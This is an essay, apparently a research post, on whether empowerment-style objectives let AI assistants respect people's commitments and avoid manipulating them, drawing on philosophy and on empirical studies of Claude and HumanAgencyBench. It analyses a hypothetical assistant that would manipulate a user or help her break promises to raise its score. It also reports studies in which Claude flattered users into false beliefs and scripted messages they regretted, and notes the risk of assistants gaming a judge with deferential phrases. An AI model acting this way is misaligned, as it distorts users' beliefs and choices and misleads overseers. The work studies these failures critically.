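Defenders of the measure can reply that many commitments, such as earning a degree, increase a person's options in the long run. Suppose a woman without a degree can choose among 16 occupations each year, which gives her 4 bits a year. Law school would leave her 2 options a year (1 bit) for three years, and then 64 occupations a year (6 bits). With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, her discounted total is about 46.5 bits with the degree and 40 without it. The assistant would support her studies at any discount factor above about 0.84.

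That is a good result, and it shows that the measure doesn't penalize commitment itself. But the degree raises her score only because of the choices it leaves open. If she then joins a small-town practice, and building it up closes off most of her other options, her score falls. An assistant that maximized her empowerment would have reason to help her through law school and then stop her from becoming any particular kind of lawyer.

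Contracts can open options too, by changing what other people do. Schelling argues that full freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself, since a person who limits her own choices gains influence over the choices of others. He mentions a textbook that stresses corporations' right to be sued as well as their right to sue. For example, if a woman has four ways to earn a living, a lender might finance a workshop that would give her sixteen, but only if a court can make her repay. Signing raises her empowerment from 2 bits to 4, as long as the assistant's model includes the lender's response.

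Once she has the money, however, the same objective favors getting her out of the contract. If the assistant can find a way, she can combine each of her sixteen options with repaying or not repaying, which makes 32 outcomes, or 5 bits. The assistant would therefore help her make promises and then help her become able to break them. Lenders who knew this might stop lending, and an assistant that looked far enough ahead could take that into account, but only where breaking a promise would reduce her future options. This would not protect a promise to a dying friend that nobody else knows about. The theorem about binding commitments in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only promises that the robot makes.

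### Writing the past into the state

A designer might try to make the measure account for her past choices by recording them in the state, such as the fact that she chose the third room on Monday. Every state she can reach from the hall then contains the same record, so she still has four reachable states and 2 bits. The measure depends on how her possible futures differ, so a fact common to all of them doesn't change it.

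The record would affect her empowerment if she could change it. Suppose she can either keep or cancel Monday's decision by staying in the hall. She then has five reachable states instead of four, which raises her empowerment from 2 bits to 2.32. But the extra 0.32 bits reward the assistant for making her decision easy to cancel, not for helping her carry it out.

Goal-based power comes a little closer to accounting for past choices, because "she has kept her promise" can be a goal if the state records the promise. But "she has broken her promise" can also be a goal, and the formula counts both equally. She has 1 bit if she can do either with certainty, and 0 if the assistant makes sure that she keeps her word.

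A designer could drop this neutrality and reward the assistant directly for commitments that people keep. The assistant would then have a reason to carry the boxes. It would also have a reason to hold her to a decision she had come to regret, unless the designer specified when a commitment lapses.

### Asking again

A more modest remedy is to have the assistant ask for confirmation before it does anything irreversible. Goal-based power gives it a reason to ask, as in Heitzig and Potham's confirmation example. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* notes that empowerment takes no account of human mistakes, so it gives the assistant no such reason.

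Whether asking again respects a choice depends on the purpose of the question. A surgeon who asks which knee to operate on is checking that she has understood the patient's decision. If she learns that the operation is riskier than she had said, she should ask whether the patient still wants it, because the patient decided on false information. But if she asks every morning whether the patient is really sure, with nothing new to report, she is treating a decision the patient has already made as still open. For someone like Sartre's young man, whose reasons don't settle the matter, each new question is another opportunity to shuffle between options without a new reason.

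The rule for stopping also matters. Suppose the woman in the hall is firm about the third room but has a 5% chance of wavering on any given day. If the assistant asks her once a day for two weeks and treats the first "no" as final, she has only about a 49% chance of getting in. If it treated the first "yes" as final, she would almost certainly get in, most likely on the first day. An assistant that scores her options would prefer to make the first "no" final, since a "no" keeps her options open. Heitzig and Potham's example is fairer, because a slip only restarts the process.

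Fixed delays have a better claim to respect people's choices. Schelling mentions legislatures that require two readings of a bill and offices that issue marriage licenses only in the daytime. He also imagines a rule that a contract binds people only after they have ratified it three times, at set intervals. These delays protect people from acting on a passing impulse. Everyone knows in advance when the delay will end, and anyone who still wants the same thing at that point gets it.

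### The case for reversibility

The argument so far assumes that an earlier decision deserves respect, but the person who has to live with a commitment may no longer share the values behind it. Bagchi (2018), in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, argues that most theories of promise and contract are too optimistic about autonomy, because people continually revise their plans and values, and a binding obligation serves the older ones at the expense of the newer. *How should we treat our future selves?* argues that a person has an obligation to preserve her own future agency, and that her future self has a "right to an open present", a claim to live by the principles she holds by then.

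The best case for using something like empowerment as a guide to commitments is that counting later options gives the assistant a reason to look for an exit before the woman commits herself, such as a lease that she can end. Existing law often preserves exits too. Schelling notes that people can't legally bind a weight-loss resort to hold them once they ask to leave, or write a will that they can't change. He also considers letting couples give up the right to divorce when they apply for a marriage license. One partner could then demand this as proof of good faith, and nobody could be confident that the other had agreed freely.

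Other dangers come from unforeseen circumstances. Schelling describes someone who has arranged to pay a penalty if he is caught smoking, then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. A parent who swore never to see her children again might need to see them in an emergency. It is difficult to design a way out that works in these cases without undoing the commitment whenever temptation returns.

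If a way out exists, someone has to judge when to use it. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one shouting to be released. Schelling found this question harder than he had expected. His first example comes from a film of *Moby Dick*, in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down to burn his wound closed while he begs them not to. Ahab lives and bears no grudge, but Schelling came to doubt that gratitude afterwards proves the sailors right, since the man who gives thanks is no longer the one in pain. He concluded that he was choosing to side with the Ahab who wants to live, not measuring which Ahab had more at stake.

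*Binding the Self* (2023) offers a test for what philosophers call Ulysses contracts, in which a person asks someone to hold her to her present intention and ignore her later objections. She has the authority to make such a contract only if, when she objects, she still holds values that her earlier instruction expresses better than her objection does. The test supports the crew in keeping Ulysses tied up if he still wants to get home while he struggles with the ropes. It wouldn't support holding a nun to her vows after she had lost her faith.

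Bratman tests a choice by how the person will see it when her plan is over. Someone who resolves to have one drink at a party, and sticks to it when she would rather have more, won't regret it the next day. He contrasts her with the person in Gregory Kavka's puzzle, in which someone earns a large reward for intending to drink a disgusting toxin and keeps the money whether or not she drinks it. If she drinks it merely because she had planned to, she will regret it. Bratman concludes that drinking it wouldn't be part of governing herself over time, even though it would carry out her plan.

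A goal-agnostic assistant can't apply either test, because it doesn't know anything about a person's values. It could still follow a procedure the woman chose. On Monday she might tell it to ask her once more on Thursday, to carry her boxes on Friday if she says yes, and to raise the matter again only if something about the room has changed. That would let her reconsider without having to defend her decision every day. But the assistant would have to treat her instructions as a reason to act, and if its objective only scores her options, it would use her instructions at most to predict what she will do.

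## Whether empowerment notices manipulation

An assistant that can predict what a person will do may also be able to change what she does by talking to her. Suppose the woman in the hall with three doors wants to live in the third room, and her assistant plays on her fears for weeks until she wants to stay in the hall.

- Before: she can reach four places, so she has 2 bits.
- After: she can reach four places, so she has 2 bits.

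The doors still work as they did, so her empowerment doesn't fall, even though the assistant has chosen how she lives. Goal-based power doesn't fall either, because it doesn't depend on which goal she has. Even effective empowerment can stay the same. If she used to take the third door seven times in ten and now stays in the hall seven times in ten, with the other three choices equally likely in both cases, her actions carry 1.36 bits before and after.

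An assistant that adds up her empowerment over time has a reason to manipulate her. If the third door starts locked and the discount factor is 0.9, the assistant's options compare as follows.

| What the assistant does | Total empowerment |
|---|---|
| Unlocks the door and lets her move in | 2 |
| Keeps the door locked | 15.8 |
| Unlocks the door and persuades her to stay in the hall | 20 |

Persuasion only has to make her very unlikely to leave. A rule against reducing her present options would stop the assistant from locking an open door, but not from persuading her to stay. Under effective empowerment, people who are certain score zero, so the assistant can raise the score more by unsettling a woman who has made up her mind than by helping her.

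If the assistant instead lies about the world, by telling her that the third door leads to a cupboard, her goal-based power falls, as it does when a robot hides what its buttons do. Her empowerment stays at 2 bits because empowerment counts even options that a person would never find. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell gives an extreme example: some fairly short sequence of keystrokes would give anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive score would count that money as already theirs. Some lies can raise goal-based power, however, and Heitzig and Potham's robot could do this by deceiving two people about each other.

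A designer might try to measure the assistant's influence over the woman directly. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent's plasticity, roughly how much its environment shapes what it does, and proves that this equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. If the assistant can send the woman to the library or the kitchen by choosing what to tell her, she has 1 bit of plasticity with respect to the assistant. She would have the same 1 bit if the assistant were honestly telling her which of the two rooms was on fire. Reducing her plasticity to zero would protect her from manipulation, but it would also prevent her from learning anything.

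### Causes behind every desire

The distinction between advice and manipulation may itself be hard to define. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that it depends on a mistaken picture of free will. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. People see some things as unpredictable by nature. Someone watching a woman reach for her coffee can't predict exactly how her hand will move but can predict that she will drink, and describes this by saying that she wants coffee.
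2. People think of their own wants as coming from a self that nothing else causes. Finding a cause weakens this impression. A person who learns that a hormone from her empty stomach is making her want food may feel a little like a puppet.
3. In the everyday sense, a person is empowered when this uncaused self gets what it wants. She is manipulated when her action traces back to someone else's will. If Bob lies to her about what a button does and she presses it, people see the press as Bob's doing.
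4. Every desire has causes in a person's biology, surroundings and circumstances. The better an AI can model her, the more of these causes it can trace, and the less sense it makes to call one desire hers and another the result of manipulation.
5. There may therefore be no clean formal line between counsel and manipulation for an AI to follow.

Byrnes supports the last step by reviewing definitions that others have proposed. Max Harms, another AI safety writer, suggested as a stopgap that an AI should avoid changing a person's values from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that the rule covers basic values and not plans, so the AI could say that a shop is closed but couldn't tell harrowing stories about pigs to make someone care more about them. Byrnes conceded that his objection might be overstated.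 The rule is still awkward because the stories about pigs might be true and worth hearing.

Another proposal is that the AI should inform people without caring what they end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits ordinary intuitions well but rejects it, because an AI that doesn't care whether people understand will explain difficult things badly, and what people believe affects what they want. A commenter suggested that the AI could try to help people understand the evidence and arguments without aiming for any particular conclusion. That would distinguish a teacher from a salesman, although the AI would still have to choose which evidence to explain first.

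Byrnes also doubts that a wish to avoid manipulation would restrain a capable AI. People who become good at changing what others want usually call it inspiration or leadership, and an AI could likewise tell itself that it was giving advice. This is his current guess about a hypothetical AI with motives modeled on the human brain, and he declines to say how far it applies to language models.

### The right causes

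Byrnes had accused Cannell of dismissing the problem of manipulable desires in one sentence. Cannell replied in the comments that the sentence was only about technical difficulties in defining empowerment. He largely agreed about manipulation itself, writing that "empowerment is not the absence of being manipulated". He added that manipulating people might sometimes be the best way to maximize their long-term potential, a trade-off he thought parents and every approach to AI alignment face.

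Cannell is right that the problem isn't unique to empowerment. An assistant trained to satisfy people's preferences also has an incentive to give them preferences that are easy to satisfy. But empowerment was supposed to protect people's self-governance without a theory of what they value, and an assistant that manipulates them for the sake of their potential doesn't protect their self-governance. The comparison with parents doesn't help much, because children have few settled values yet, and most parents expect to stop shaping them.

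Other commenters replied as compatibilists, who hold that people can be free even if everything they do has causes. One wrote that people act most freely when the most important explanation of what they do ends in their own psychology rather than in their surroundings or someone else's schemes. Another described the will as an appetite for what reason judges to be good. On that view, manipulation leads people away from seeing things as they are, typically by deceiving them or bypassing their reason. A parent who argues a child out of taking drugs changes what the child wants without manipulating the child.

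On a compatibilist view, autonomy requires that desires have the right causes, and Dworkin and Christman's conditions on how desires form describe such causes. This undermines Byrnes's fourth step. A friend may know the woman well enough to predict that she will choose the third room, but the choice is still hers. An AI that could trace every cause of her wish could also trace which causes worked through her own reflection and which worked through its lies, and knowing her better might make them easier to tell apart.

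The compatibilist reply helps less with hard cases. An AI that knew her very well might be able to lead her to either of two conclusions by saying only true things in a carefully chosen order. She would have reasoned about each statement, so it is unclear whether the AI would have bypassed her judgment. Byrnes could therefore be wrong about why the line is hard to draw and still be right that nobody has defined it exactly.

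One of the commenters' tests is whether the outcome depends on who is listening, which can be measured in bits. An AI that wants everyone to love pink ponies will bring every listener to that conclusion, while an adviser's conversations will end differently for different people. Suppose four residents of the hall each first want a different place. If an adviser helps each of them get there, where a resident ends up carries 2 bits of information about what she first wanted. If a manipulator talks all four into the library, it carries 0 bits. But an honest warning that everywhere else is on fire would also send all four to the library and score 0, and a manipulator who persuaded each resident to want her neighbor's favorite place would score 2.

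Another commenter proposed calling a change of mind legitimate if the person would trust the resulting opinion in advance. Many people expect that they would enjoy heroin and want more, but refuse it because they don't trust that later desire. Byrnes found the word helpful as a label for a complicated mixture of human wishes, but not as a definition.

People can still agree about clear cases without a definition. Byrnes allows that an AI could learn people's judgments of which conversations are good or bad, although he worries that the AI might influence those judgments over time. Two studies of existing AI assistants rely on such judgments.

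### Conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer site for Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude. It counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions are out of line with their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, an assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into putting economic growth above the nature she cares about, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

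Under this definition, empowerment depends on how people handle their situation, not how many options it gives them. Even a prisoner can be empowered, but someone who acts effectively on values that a manipulator has planted is not empowered.

Because a transcript rarely shows what a person values, the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could lead to one of the three distortions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each distortion. When it rated the potential moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. The researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations, not individual users' conversations.

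| Distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software. The figures for actual distortions are probably too low, since people may not notice one or come back to report it.

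The most common way of distorting beliefs was flattery. In some conversations, Claude repeatedly agreed with a user that relatives or government agencies were stalking them. Value judgments were most at risk when Claude judged people's characters, such as by calling a partner toxic. For actions, the most common pattern was Claude writing a complete script. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

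Empowerment would not reflect the harm in those messages, because an assistant that can write any message a user might want to send adds to what she can bring about, and she can still write her own.

Anthropic stresses in its summary of the study that users are "not being passively manipulated". The users asked what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. So the study is only limited evidence of manipulation in the ordinary sense, where someone steers another person toward an end. It is better evidence that people can hand over their judgment while keeping all their options, which counting options would also fail to detect.

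To find out how users felt about such exchanges, the researchers analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user's value judgments or actions had been distorted, but it stayed above average when a user had adopted a false belief.

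This pattern fits the idea that people can't object to a deception they haven't noticed. The low ratings are less informative, because the model often identified those cases partly by regret. The ratings also came only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

If developers trained assistants on such ratings alone, they might reward the distortions. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program trained to predict which replies people prefer and used to train assistants. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. The likelihood of it choosing a disempowering reply changed little when it had more replies to choose from. So the preference model neither strongly encouraged nor reliably discouraged such replies.

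### Six ways to support agency

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested how assistants respond to artificial requests, whereas the Claude study looked at what happened to users. They define human agency as the capacity to shape one's future willfully by taking action, and they chose six behaviors that they think support it. For each behavior, a language model wrote 3,000 requests, which the researchers automatically narrowed to 500. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored the replies by deducting points from ten. The first round covered 20 assistants, and a revised version of the paper covers 25.

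| Behavior | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Respecting a user's unusual value | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Pointing out an error the user didn't ask about | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage Learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
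| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declining to act as a user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

Newer models often asked more clarifying questions. The four highest scorers among the latest ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81% on this measure, while twelve older models scored below 10%. But scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from around 90% for Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4 models. The newest models tested date from the summer of 2025, so the results may not describe current assistants.

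Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's. In these tests, a user has to weigh an odd value against something conventional. She might prefer a badly paid job because the company's name is a palindrome, and an assistant loses points if it steers her toward better pay.

Sturgeon and colleagues chose strange values so that an assistant's safety rules and moral views wouldn't affect the result, but this makes the result hard to interpret. A friend who told her how much the palindrome would cost her over ten years might be giving good advice, and she could still take the job. The test also scores a single reply to an imaginary user, so it can't show whether an assistant changes anyone's values.

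### Judging authenticity

Both studies come closer than empowerment to what philosophers mean by autonomy, because they consider whether people's beliefs are true and their values are their own. But someone has to decide what counts as distortion or support, and the two studies don't always agree. Sturgeon and colleagues deduct points when an assistant makes an important decision for a user who asks it to, whereas *Who's in Charge?* defines deferring to an assistant as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that don't fit the person's values.

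People disagree about individual cases too. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, each person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. Agreement between pairs of models was higher, at 0.72 to 0.80, but this may only mean that they were trained on similar material. The o3 model's agreement with the average person was 0.58, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for average opinion. But average opinion can't establish whether a particular person's values are authentic.

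The Claude study also compared its ratings with human labels, and more than 95% were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones. The judge was also a Claude model assessing conversations with Claude, so it may have shared some of the assistant's blind spots.

Better judges would still lack information about a person's history. Of the two nuns in the same convent, one chose her vows freely and the other was raised to fear any other life, but both might write to an assistant that they want to obey their superior. Christman's test depends on how each came to want this, which a single conversation is unlikely to reveal. Flagging both nuns would condemn a way of life, but flagging neither would miss the upbringing that makes the second less autonomous.

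These judgments become riskier when developers train on them. *Who's in Charge?* recommends that preference models account for empowerment, in the paper's sense of the word, while Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against using their scores as targets. In the preference-model experiment, the judge sometimes rated two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained on that judge's ratings could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice. The phrase wouldn't change a user's empowerment score, because she could do the same things with or without it.
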